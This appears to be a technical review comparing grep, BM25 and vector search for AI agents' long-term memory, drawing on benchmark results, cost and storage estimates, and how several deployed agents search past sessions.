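This is weak evidence about an agent that someone uses for years, because the longest history had 66 sessions, or about two months of use at one session a day. The distractors came from LongMemEval's filler, which probably has fewer near-misses than a real user's history.

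Searching files directly worked poorly on a much larger collection. Wang and colleagues tested search on a growing store of company records, including with an agent that searched the raw files. On the full collection of about 512,000 documents, the agent scored 18 points below a single BM25 search. It found at least one of the right documents for 39.0% of the questions, against 71.6% for BM25.

When both systems had found a relevant document, the agent scored higher, 85.9 against 73.8, so its weakness was finding documents. When Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's file tools with BM25 search, it no longer fell behind. That collection is far larger than one person's history, but the result suggests that an agent with a long record benefits from a ranked index, even if it keeps grep for exact strings.

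### Two scores for the same condition

The full-history runs in the distractor experiment seem to use the same setup as the main experiment's inline runs. They have the same models, harnesses, number of questions and history lengths. Yet the results are very different:

| Model | Harness | Grep, distractor experiment | Vector, distractor experiment | Grep's lead there | Grep's lead in the main experiment |
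|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 89.7 | 92.2 | −2.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 94.0 | 72.4 | 21.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 83.6 | 87.9 | −4.3 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 81.9 | 44.0 | 37.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 78.5 | 82.8 | −4.3 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 86.6 | 84.5 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 78.5 | 89.7 | −11.2 | 6.9 |
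| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 89.2 | 83.6 | 5.6 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 70.7 | 74.1 | −3.4 | 19.9 |

Vector search leads in five of the nine rows, though it led in none of them in the main experiment. Grep still has the higher average, but without the two Claude Code rows, vector search leads by 2.6 points on average. Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code got 89 questions right in the main experiment and 109 in this one.

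Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain a change of 20 answers. Chanhnourack (2026, *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*) ran one system twice on all 500 LongMemEval-S questions. It got 479 and 475 right, and eight verdicts changed between the runs. When the judge regraded the first run's answers, three verdicts changed. That system searches with fixed code, and an agent that writes its own queries varies more. But even REFIND's runs on 50 questions differed by at most 8 points, compared with the 17-point change here.

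So the setups probably differed somewhere. The paper describes Claude Code and Gemini CLI as using "bash search on the same corpus" in the distractor experiment. If the main experiment gave them a dedicated grep tool instead, that could explain some of the change in those harnesses. It wouldn't explain why GPT-5.4 with grep in Chronos fell from 104 correct answers to 91.

The paper's appendix breaks down the Chronos grep scores by question type for inline delivery with the full history, the same condition as the main experiment. But the breakdown adds up to 104 correct answers for Opus 4.6 and 91 for GPT-5.4, which are the totals from the distractor experiment. The paper therefore has two sets of scores for what it describes as one condition, and it doesn't show which set is right.

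The most stable result is grep's lead in Claude Code, where it beat vector search with both Claude models in both experiments whenever the results were inline. The size of that lead is uncertain, though, because with Opus 4.6 it was 1.7 points in one experiment and 21.6 in the other.

### What "grep-only" means in Chronos

The Chronos agent had help from vector search even when its only search tool was grep. Before the agent starts, Chronos runs a vector search with the user's question and takes the 100 closest exchanges. A reranker picks the best 15, and the harness adds the turns just before and after each one. The agent reads all of this before its first search, so the "grep-only" rows in Chronos measure one vector search followed by grep.

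How much these initial results help depends on the model. When Sen and colleagues removed them in the Chronos paper but left the agent both search tools, Opus 4.6's score fell by 3.4 points and GPT-4o's by 16.4. The models in the later study are closer to Opus 4.6, so the initial results probably added a few points for most of them. The company harnesses didn't have these results, and grep still won all five of their inline comparisons in the main experiment, so the initial results can't fully explain grep's lead.

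Grep also benefited from work that a model did in advance. Besides recording events with their dates, Chronos stores two to four paraphrases of each event that avoid its main words, to help text search. For example, a message about buying a Fitbit gets the paraphrase "picked up a fitness tracker". These paraphrases can include words that a later question might use, so grep can find some events that were originally described in different words. Grep over ordinary chat logs wouldn't have that advantage.

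Chronos probably put vector search at a disadvantage by reranking its results against the user's original question instead of the agent's new query. If an agent searches first for the garage and then for "brake repair", the second list will still favour results that resemble the user's question, which reduces the benefit of searching again.

In the Chronos paper's own comparison, vector search did about as well as grep, and using both was clearly better:

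| Search tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Grep and vector | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| Grep only | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| Vector only | 83.6 | 80.2 |

Grep beats vector search by four questions with Opus 4.6, and vector search beats grep by three with GPT-4o. Either difference could easily be chance. Having both gives a larger gain over the better single method, of 9 questions with Opus 4.6 and 15 with GPT-4o. Sen and colleagues didn't test the two together in *Is Grep All You Need?*, although a developer can give an agent both tools.

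No one appears to have repeated the ten comparisons. The closest test is by Zhu and Wu, who removed search methods from Agent Zero Memory and ran all 500 LongMemEval questions. Grep-style search answered two fewer questions correctly than embeddings. In REFIND, Li and colleagues found a gap of about one question between BM25 and vector search. Both results come from systems with their own prompts and stores, so they don't show what would happen in Claude Code or Codex, but neither suggests a lead of 11 points.

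*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites the grep study among work in which the harness is part of the memory. It warns that such systems may improve because the model has more convenient access to its tools, even if the memory itself is no better. Sen and colleagues "do not claim that grep 'beats' vector in general". They limit their conclusion to questions like LongMemEval's, where the answer is often a literal phrase in the chat. They expect embeddings might do better on material such as scientific abstracts or program code, where the evidence rarely repeats the question's words.

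## Which questions defeat both methods?

Keyword search and vector search both rank messages by how closely they resemble the query, by words or by meaning. This works when the answer is a phrase in a message about the same subject. It works badly when the evidence is spread over many sessions, the question depends on a date, a fact has since changed, the user never mentioned the answer, or the user implied a preference without stating it.

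### Evidence scattered over many sessions

LongMemEval's question about how many musical instruments the user owns depends on four messages, in which the user mentions playing a Fender guitar a lot, having had a Yamaha guitar for eight years, wanting a technician for a Korg piano and thinking of selling a drum set. None of these messages is about owning instruments, so many other messages can resemble the question just as closely.

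A count is right only if the search finds every relevant message. If a user mentions four instruments in four separate messages, and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one independently, it finds all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 80% each, that falls to 41%, and nothing in a list of three instruments shows that a fourth is missing. The number of results also limits the count. If a user mentions 40 runs in 40 separate messages, a search that returns ten messages can show at most a quarter of the runs.

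In *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026), a preprint that compares seven ways of giving a model its history, BM25 recovered only about 13% of the evidence turns for LoCoMo's 281 multi-hop questions. Lysenstøen found that BM25 ranked a correct session first for 43.4% of such questions, but a whole session has many more words to match than a single turn, and finding one correct session was enough to count as a success.

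The preprint also tested 254 LongMemEval questions that involved dates, several sessions or a missing answer. BM25 scored 10.2 points below a model that read the whole history, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). The figure pools the three kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from evidence scattered across sessions. On 160 LoCoMo questions, BM25 scored higher than a model that read the whole history, 39.4% to 30.6%, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

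Returning neighbouring turns raised REFIND's score on LongMemEval-S by 9.2 points, but it can't connect facts mentioned months apart, such as a guitar in March and a drum set in June.

To put scattered facts into a common form, Wu and colleagues had a model extract short statements about the user from each round, then indexed them together with the original text. Recall@5 rose from 0.582 to 0.644 on the 500-session histories. Storing only the extracted statements made answers worse overall because it lost detail, but improved answers to multi-session questions. They suggest that extraction describes the same kind of fact in the same way across sessions, which makes the facts easier to find and compare.

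Another approach links sessions before any question arrives. *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLoc, a system that links stored items with similar meanings and sessions that follow one another in time. When a question arrives, each item passes part of its score along its links. For Q2, about the faulty vehicle, T3 (the car at the garage) could raise the score of T4 (the mechanic's diagnosis) because T4 comes next. Without the links, Recall@10 fell from 90.1% to 85.7% on LoCoMo and from 94.5% to 93.0% on LongMemEval-S. MemLoc's reranker can't explain these differences, because it only reorders the ten sessions that the search has found.

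Grep can't reliably count events, even though it can return every match instead of the best ten, because a matching line may not describe a separate event and some events are described in other words. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) gives an agent a grep tool with a mode that reports only the number of matching lines. In that mode, a search for "run" would count a plan to go running, two messages about the same run and a program the user couldn't get to run, and it would miss "did 5k before work".

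### Relative dates

Keyword search misses a date written as "yesterday", and vector search does little better, because the same word means a different day in each message. If the user asks, "What did I do two months ago?", the closest matches may be old messages that contain "two months ago" but refer to some other month. The messages that answer the question could be about any subject, as long as they have the right date.

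Wu and colleagues added dates to both the index and the query. When storing the conversations, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted events whose dates it could infer, and the program indexed each round or session by those dates. When a question arrived, another model turned any reference to time into a start and end date, and the search skipped everything outside that range. This table shows recall on the temporal questions of LongMemEval-M, with GPT-4o choosing the range:

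| Stored items | Recall@5, no range | Recall@5, with range | Recall@10, no range | Recall@10, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 0.421 | 0.451 | 0.499 | 0.495 |
| Rounds plus extracted facts | 0.489 | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.722 |
| Sessions | 0.639 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| Sessions plus extracted facts | 0.684 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.797 |

Wu and colleagues report average relative gains of 11.3% for rounds and 6.8% for sessions, equal to 5.9 and 4.6 percentage points. The average for rounds depends heavily on one result, a rise from 0.550 to 0.722. The other three gains average under 5%.

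A wrong date range is worse than none, because it removes the evidence before the search begins. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the range, Recall@5 fell in all four rows of the table. The model often made up a range for questions that had no time reference. For a question about whether the user had started the tomato or the marigold seeds first, it limited the search to the ten days before the question. REFIND lowers this risk by telling its agent to first search without dates.

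Sen and colleagues' Chronos works out the dates of events when it stores the conversation. A model reads each session in batches of up to 25 turns and records events, each with a subject, verb and object, such as "Caroline attended a support group". It uses the date of the conversation to give each event a start and end time. "Yesterday" becomes a single day, while "recently" becomes a window that covers every day it could mean. The agent can search both these events and the original turns within a range of dates. To answer "How many times did I exercise in May?", it can look up exercise events dated in May.

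On 116 LongMemEval questions, removing the event store lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.1% to 58.6%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 94.8% to 92.2%. The 58.9% gain reported for GPT-4o in the paper's abstract is the 34.5-point difference divided by the lower score.

Even for GPT-4o, the event store probably helps less than that. Without it, GPT-4o correctly answered only 7 of the 16 questions about a single thing the user had said, down from 14. Finding one remark shouldn't require a list of events, and GPT-4o got 81.4% of such questions right on the full test when it read the whole history. So the version without events may have had some other fault.

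Removing only the date filter lowered GPT-4o's score to 78.4% and Opus 4.6's to 92.2%. On the 31 temporal questions, Opus 4.6 got one more right without the filter. A strong model can apparently work out most of these dates from the messages, at least in a history of about 50 sessions.

Some date questions also have wrong reference answers. *Locomo-Plus* (Li et al.) describes a LoCoMo question about a charity race that Melanie had run "last Saturday". The reference answer is Sunday, and both human graders followed it and marked a correct answer wrong.

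### Facts that later changed

Suppose a user writes "I live in Leeds" in January and "The flat in York is finally unpacked" in September. For the question "Where do I live?", both search methods will probably rank the January message first, because it directly states where the user lives. Neither method's score depends on which message is newer.

If the search returns both the old and the new message with their dates, a model can usually choose the right one. On LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions, Chronos got 75 right with GPT-4o and all 78 with Opus 4.6. *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* tested 72 of these questions, and plain BM25 got 73.6% right. A memory that kept only the latest value of each fact, which should suit such questions, got 37.5% when an 8B model extracted the facts and 66.7% when a 70B model did.

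Questions become much harder when they combine several changed facts. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes true statements paired with altered versions that contradict them. The altered version always comes later and has a higher serial number, and the prompt tells the model to trust the higher number. A single-step question might ask in which country a tool was created, and a multi-step question might ask where a person's spouse died.

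Suppose the list first gives Anna's spouse as Boris and later as Carl, and also includes where each man died. If the question is "Where did Anna's spouse die?", the statement about Carl's death shares no name with it and is no closer to it in meaning than any other statement about a death. The model can search for Carl only after finding both statements about Anna's spouse and choosing the newer one. If it chooses Boris instead, it will find where he died, and the mistake won't be apparent.

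The scores below are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in every row except the last. The REFIND figures are from Li and colleagues.

| Method | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.0 | 3.0 |
| Three newer embedding models | 28.0–29.0 | 3.0–4.0 |
| Contriever, an older embedding model | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| HippoRAG 2, a structured memory | 54.0 | 5.0 |
| REFIND, repeated BM25 search | 62.7 | 8.8 |
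| GPT-4o-mini reading the most recent text that fits | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini reading all the text | 78.0 | 28.0 |

REFIND's 8.8% was the best multi-step score among the systems using GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-5-mini scored more than three times as high without any search.

REFIND's lead over the other GPT-4o-mini systems may also be partly an artefact of text length. The test comes in four lengths, from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues tested 400 questions of each kind, apparently 100 per length. Hu and colleagues' scores for the other systems seem to come from the longest version alone, which would leave out the shorter, easier texts included in REFIND's average. In a separate check, GPT-4o scored 28% on multi-step questions at 6,000 tokens and 10% at 32,000, so its average over all four lengths would be at least 9.5%, but Hu and colleagues' main table gives it 5%.

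Multi-step questions get much harder as the text gets longer, even without a search step. OpenAI's o4-mini, reading the text directly, answered 80% of them correctly at 6,000 tokens and 14% at 32,000. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) checked whether the top ten search results contained the right answer. They did for all 100 single-step questions at both lengths, but for only 28–37% of multi-step questions at 6,000 tokens and 17–19% at 32,000. So a search for a changed fact usually finds the new version, and the difficulty in single-step questions is choosing it over the old one. In multi-step questions, the search often fails because the query lacks a name needed to find the answer.

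Splitting the question into steps should help, but the model has to recognise the steps. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a model first extracts the facts needed to answer a question and groups them by relation, such as all statements about who Anna's spouse is. When GPT-4o-mini did this in one pass, it found both necessary groups for only 34 of 100 multi-step questions, usually because it merged different relations into one group. Splitting the question into steps first made the grouped approach more accurate than an ungrouped one, by 14 points with GPT-4o-mini and 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably handle multi-step questions more reliably.

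### Things the user never said

Suppose the user asks, "When did I pay the Henriksen invoice?" The user sent that invoice to somebody else and never paid it. Both search methods would return T2, about sending the Henriksen invoice on 5 March, and T1, about paying the Hendricks invoice on 3 March. Together, they contain nearly every word of the question, and each includes a plausible date.

Similarity shows that a message is about the same subject as the question, but not that it contains the answer. Vector search always returns something, so the model always has material to build an answer from. That material is usually close to the subject, because people's mistaken questions are mostly about real parts of their lives. One LongMemEval question is about a 30-gallon fish tank that the history never mentions, and the messages about two smaller tanks match it almost as well as a message containing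 the answer would.

The evidence that search results cause false answers is mixed. *Locomo-Plus* (Li et al.) also tested GPT-4o on the original LoCoMo questions. The model handled 49.0% of the adversarial questions correctly when given the whole conversation, and 49.4–59.7% when given only five segments found by vector search, depending on the embedding model. But its score on single-hop questions fell from 78.1% to between 39% and 50%, so it may have declined to answer more often simply because the search had found less.

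Three memory systems, Mem0, SeCom and A-Mem, did about as well as the full conversation on single-hop questions but handled only 30.5–35.2% of the adversarial ones correctly. That fits the idea that relevant-looking results encourage a model to answer. The choice of model mattered more than either effect. When given the whole conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 73.0% of the adversarial questions correctly and GPT-5-nano 17.5%.

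In Chronos, Sen and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the stronger Opus 4.6 did not reduce invented answers. Many of these errors came on questions with no answer, where the model made assumptions about the user instead of declining to answer.

Keyword search can at least return no results. If REFIND's agent saves no evidence, REFIND tells the answering model that the search found no relevant history and instructs it to say when information is insufficient.

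But an empty grep result, like the one for "vehicle" in the example messages, shows only that the string is missing. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* notes that the agent has to write patterns that match the text in the log, so the meaning of an empty result depends on how good those patterns were.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the user once mentioned a dental appointment. If a search for "dentist" would find such a mention 60% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%, which is too high for the agent to say the user never mentioned one. If the agent also searches for "tooth", "teeth", "filling" and "crown", and the searches together would find 95% of mentions, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. Even then, it is more accurate for the agent to say it found no mention of an appointment than to say the user never went to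 one.

### Preferences the user implied

Suppose a user says they are preparing for an exam and want to avoid distractions, and weeks later asks whether to start a new TV series. A good answer would mention the exam, but the question shares neither words nor subject with the earlier message. Both methods would look for messages about television, and getting better at that would make them less likely to return the one about the exam.

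This example comes from Li and colleagues' *Locomo-Plus*, which tests whether a model uses such remarks. Models wrote short exchanges that reveal a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value, and paired each with a later message that the exchange should influence. In one pair, a person gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. Months later, the person says they barely recognise who they were when they grabbed whatever sounded good. Li and colleagues used BM25 and an embedding model to remove pairs in which the exchange and the later message were too similar. They had people check the rest, then inserted them into LoCoMo conversations.

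| Method | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0, SeCom or A-Mem | 57.2–59.6 | 14.9–17.2 |
| GPT-4o with vector search | 37.2–45.3 | 12.3–15.6 |

GPT-4o scored 5 to 9 points lower on LoCoMo-Plus with vector search than when it read the whole conversation. The larger problem is that models seldom used the relevant remark even when it was in their context. Li and colleagues didn't test BM25 as a search method, but their filter removed the pairs that BM25 would have matched best.

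Because of the filter, these scores also can't show how often search fails on implied preferences in ordinary use. The scoring is strict, since a reply has to acknowledge the earlier remark or adapt to it. Some of the later messages are statements rather than questions. In one, a parent who protects their team at work from burnout realises that their own family is exhausted. A sympathetic reply that didn't mention the team would count as wrong, though many people would find it good.

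The evidence for LongMemEval's 30 preference questions is easier to find because it is usually about the same subject as the question. For example, a request for photography accessories and an earlier question about cleaning a Sony lens are both about cameras. Chronos got 24 of the 30 right with GPT-4o and all 30 with Opus 4.6.

Telling the agent what kind of information to look for may also help, because its search then no longer depends on the question's wording. When Sen and colleagues removed Chronos's tailored instructions, GPT-4o answered three of seven preference questions correctly instead of six, while Opus 4.6 still got all seven right. For the question about the TV series, the instruction would have to tell the agent to look for the user's current plans and commitments. None of the systems tested on LoCoMo-Plus did better than the same model reading the whole conversation.

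## What does each method cost as the history grows?

Storing and indexing one person's messages costs very little with any search method. Most of the money and time goes to running the language model, so the price and speed of an answer depend mainly on how much text the model processes.

Rereading everything is cheap for a short history, but the total grows quickly. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the formula. If each turn adds *t* tokens and the harness sends the whole history again every time, then after *n* turns the model has read:

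total tokens = *t* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

If each turn adds 500 tokens and the agent resends its full history every turn, it uses about 2.5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 250 million over 1,000. A system that always passes on 5,000 tokens would use 5 million over the same 1,000 turns.

### When is the history too long to reread?

Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, measured how long a history can get before rereading all of it stops being a good choice. They compared the memory system Mem0 with models that read the whole history. Their test has 75,336 questions about simulated conversations between office workers and an assistant. Histories run from 2 to 300 conversations of 80–120 messages each, and the evidence for each question is in one to six messages.

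At the start of a history, the models that read everything got 94.7% of questions about facts the user had stated right, and Mem0 got 77.5%. At 300 conversations, Mem0 did much worse on questions that needed several facts:

| Facts needed | Whole history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 38% |
| 6 | 83% | 25% |

Reading the whole history cost about 0.1 cents per question at first and 9 cents at 300 conversations, while Mem0 stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 cents. The time to answer by reading the whole history rose from one or two seconds to 23 seconds. Mem0 took three to seven seconds throughout, so it was faster once the history passed 10 to 20 conversations.

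Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that reading the whole history works best for about the first 30 conversations and remains workable up to about 150. Between 150 and 300, they suggest having a model extract the relevant facts from blocks of ten conversations, and beyond 300 they recommend search. These thresholds are judgements about an acceptable price, and the paper isn't consistent about them, since one passage makes Mem0 the default after only 50 to 100 conversations. The reported cost of reading 300 conversations ranges from 1.9 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 52 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different kind of question.

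Mem0 searches extracted facts instead of the original messages, and extraction loses detail, so the accuracy gap doesn't show that search is worse than rereading. REFIND, which searches the original text repeatedly, did better on 50 LongMemEval-S questions than the same model reading the whole history. Each history has about 50 sessions, well inside the range where Pakhomov and colleagues prefer rereading.

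### The discount for repeated text

AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) calculates how this discount affects the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for cached input tokens, so rereading a cached history of 100,000 tokens costs as much as reading 10,000 new ones.

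In tests on LongMemEval with GPT-5-mini as the answering model, reading a full history of about 101,600 tokens cost 2.9 cents per question without the caching discount. Building a Mem0 store for the same history cost 4.35 cents once, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. With the discount, the store became cheaper than reading the full history after about ten questions. But the discount applies only to recently processed text, so someone who asks one question a week would probably pay full price each time, and the store would then be cheaper from the second question.

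Mem0's saving came with lower accuracy. It got 49.0% of the questions right, compared with 82.4% for rereading, because it had reduced each history to about 2,900 tokens of facts.

Nearly all of the 4.35 cents went to extracting facts. Embedding all 103,183 facts from 500 histories cost 3.7 cents, or about 2 cents per million tokens. At that price, embedding a full original history would cost about 0.2 cents. As early as the first question, a system that searched the original text could therefore cost less than one full-price reading of the whole history, even if it passed a tenth of that history to the model.

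According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), the memory systems A-Mem and EverMemOS processed 21 and 13 tokens, respectively, for every token of conversation they stored. Threader, the paper's own system, builds its index without calling a language model. It indexed 100,000 tokens in 18 seconds, more than 110 times faster than either of the other two.

### Storing and updating the index

Suppose a store holds one million messages averaging 200 bytes each, or about 35 words. The text takes up 200 MB. A 1,536-dimension embedding, at 4 bytes per number, takes 6,144 bytes, so the vectors take up about 6.1 GB, thirty times as much as the text. The BM25 estimate in the table assumes 20 different content words per message and 8 bytes per index entry.

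| | Grep | BM25 | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage beyond the text | None | About 160 MB | About 6.1 GB |
| Work for a new message | Add a line to the file | Add about 20 index entries | Compute one embedding |
| Work for a search | Read all 200 MB | Read the entries for the query's words | Embed the query and compare vectors |
| What forces a rebuild | Nothing | New rules for splitting or shortening words | A new embedding model |

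A long message gets the same size of vector as a short one, so the ratio of vectors to text depends on message length. If the messages averaged 2,000 bytes, the vectors would take up only three times as much space as the text. Vectors with more dimensions also take up more space. Zhu and Wu's Agent Zero Memory uses 3,072 dimensions, which would double the total size of the vectors to 12.3 GB.

At 100 messages a day, one person would take 27 years to write a million messages. A year of messages would take up about 7 MB as text and 224 MB as vectors, which fits easily on a phone. The difference matters more for a service with many users. For 10,000 people with a year of history each, the text would take up 73 GB and the vectors 2.2 TB.

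Searches over one person's history are also fast with any method. A program that reads a gigabyte per second would scan a year of messages in about 7 milliseconds and the full million in 0.2 seconds. For vectors, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) measured a median of 85 microseconds to search 1,000 vectors held in the agent's own process, and 352 microseconds in a separate database on the same machine. If the time grows in proportion to the number of vectors, a year of messages would take 3 to 13 milliseconds. The vector times exclude embedding the query, which probably takes longer than the lookup when the embedding model runs on another company's servers.

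Changing the embedding model means embedding everything again, because vectors from two models aren't comparable. An early version of the agent OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, recorded which embedding model had built its index and rebuilt the whole index if the model changed. Rebuilding takes time and requires the original text. At 2 cents per million tokens and about 50 tokens per message, it would cost about a dollar for a million messages and less than 4 cents for a year of one person's messages.

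The index has little effect on the total cost even in a larger store. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) compared methods on 745 questions about 120,000 messages. Vector search used 14.87 million tokens, including those for embedding every message once, and cost $39.64 in total. BM25 used 5.66 million tokens and cost $38.68. These totals exclude any charge for the embedding model, since it can run locally, but at the price above, the extra 9.2 million tokens would have added less than 20 cents.

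### Searching repeatedly costs more than the index

Each round of agentic search requires another call to the language model, which rereads the earlier results along with the new ones. On LongMemEval, the eight models that Zhu and Wu tested in Agent Zero Memory read 11,000 to 24,500 tokens per question. The median time per question ranged from 6 to 21 seconds, and the average cost from 0.18 cents with DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 5.2 cents with Claude Opus 4.8. These figures don't include the cost of building the system's three stores.

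Answering a question with GPT-5.6 Sol cost 3.1 cents and took about 16 seconds. For 3.1 cents, a developer could embed about ten months of one person's messages. BM25 and vector search differ by only a few milliseconds, which is not noticeable in a 16-second answer.

Searching may not be cheaper than rereading a cached history. Claude Opus 4.8 read 23,779 tokens per question when searching, of which 14,898 were cached. With the 90% discount on cached tokens, that costs as much as about 10,400 new tokens, nearly the same as rereading a whole cached LongMemEval-S history of 105,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, searching cost as much as about 5,800 new tokens, roughly half the cost of rereading. Searching saves more if the history is longer or the cache has expired.

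On LoCoMo, four of the seven models Zhu and Wu tested read more tokens per question than the whole conversation contains. DeepSeek-v4-Pro read 49,058 tokens, while the conversations average about 17,400. The models generally used more tokens on LoCoMo than on LongMemEval, although LoCoMo's histories are about a sixth as long. One likely reason is that LoCoMo questions need more pieces of evidence and so take more searches.

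### GrepMem: a complete log and grep

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* tested whether grep still works when the history is many times longer than the context window. Its system, GrepMem, searches the agent's own record of a long task, including tool results, rather than months of chat. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, has a context window of 32,768 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The harness adds every message and tool result to a text log, which the model can search with grep after the first summary.

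The researchers compared GrepMem with three other ways of handling a full window. The first keeps only the summaries. The second, called masking, replaces old tool results with placeholders. The last is modelled on the memory system MemGPT and gives the model a notepad, an archive and a search over earlier messages. They trained the same model separately with each method, using reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

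| Task | Summaries only | Masking | MemGPT-style | GrepMem | GrepMem before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values stored under a key | 13.9 | 20.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| Service logs | 6.6 | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 75.0 |
| Three research questions at once | 38.1 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 40.9 |
| Agent records kept in a file | 45.5 | 44.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Agent records read in pieces | 45.2 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 45.8 |

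The first two tasks come from the ContextBench test. The model reads a stream of records, from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens long, and gets the questions only afterwards. Methods that discard detail got at most 21% right, because there was no way to tell in advance which values would be needed. GrepMem got 95% to 97% right and stayed accurate as the streams grew. The longest stream is about nine times as long as the longest histories in Sen and colleagues' distractor experiment, although records are easier to search than chat.

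On these streams, GrepMem used 2.51 million tokens, 19% more than summaries alone and 29% of the 8.60 million that the MemGPT-style memory used. The saving over the MemGPT-style memory was smaller on the other tasks. When the model read agent records in pieces, GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone and scored 0.9 points higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Many of the questions about these records are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

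Grep suits the keys and log lines especially well because a question about a stored value contains the exact key, and a question about a log asks for lines that meet stated conditions. The MemGPT-style memory also found nearly every stored value but got only half of the log questions right. Its search counts matching messages, each of which can contain many log lines, while GrepMem's counts matching lines. Some log questions ask for a count, so this difference probably explains much of the gap.

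None of the memory methods used embeddings. The original MemGPT searches its archive with embeddings, but the version in this comparison used BM25 for the archive and matched exact strings in earlier messages. The research task did use an embedding model to search web documents, but it was the same for every method. The results therefore show that a complete log beats summaries when exact details matter, but not whether grep beats vector search. Vector search would probably struggle with thousands of nearly identical records, as it does with the Hendricks and Henriksen invoices.

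Training helped most on the service logs, where GrepMem's score rose by 20 points. The model may have learned to write better search patterns and to count more reliably. On the research questions, GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries is less secure than it looks, because the summaries' score fell from 45.2 before training to 38.1 after it. The score had been 42.9 one evaluation earlier. GrepMem started at 40.9, and after training it scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained summaries.

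### How agents in use search past sessions

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can search a user's past chats on paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the searches appear as tool calls and use retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding text and giving it to a model. This could use keyword search, vector search or both. Claude also saves notes on individual topics, separately from the chats. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session with an empty context window and loads the user's instruction files and Claude's own notes from earlier work.

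OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, uses hybrid search. According to its *Memory search*, it runs BM25 and vector search in parallel and merges the results using weights. If no embedding model is available, it uses keyword search alone. By default it searches only the agent's notes, and the user has to turn on search for past conversations. An optional setting halves a note's weight every 30 days. That helps with questions about recent events, but by late June it would reduce an early March note about the Hendricks invoice to about 8% of its original weight.

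Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, searches all past sessions by keyword, without embeddings. Nous Research's *Sessions* describes a search tool built on the SQLite database's text index. For the best match, the tool returns the five messages before and after, along with the first and last three messages of the session. It returns other matches in a shorter form, and the agent can scroll through any session that looks promising. Hermes also keeps a second index of three-character pieces, described in Nous Research's *Session Storage*, which lets it find parts of words.

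By default, Hermes returns only messages that contain every word of the query. A search for "Hendricks invoice" finds T1, but "Hendriks invoice" finds nothing, so the agent has to search again with fewer words or with OR between them.

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* compares this search with the short notes that Hermes adds to every prompt, which take up about 1,300 tokens. A search takes about 20 milliseconds and adds tokens only when the agent uses it. Nous Research calls the search free because it makes no model calls, but the agent's model still has to read the results.

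The Hermes database can grow much faster than the estimated 200 bytes per message. Nous Research reports that one database reached 384 MB at about 1,000 sessions, which made it slower to index new messages and list old sessions. That is about 384 KB per session, roughly forty times the text of an average LongMemEval session. Hermes also stores and indexes what its tools return, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

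A user can limit this growth by having Hermes delete ended sessions after 90 days without activity. If the session with the Hendricks invoice ended on 3 March, Hermes would delete it in early June, and no search could find the invoice number later that month.
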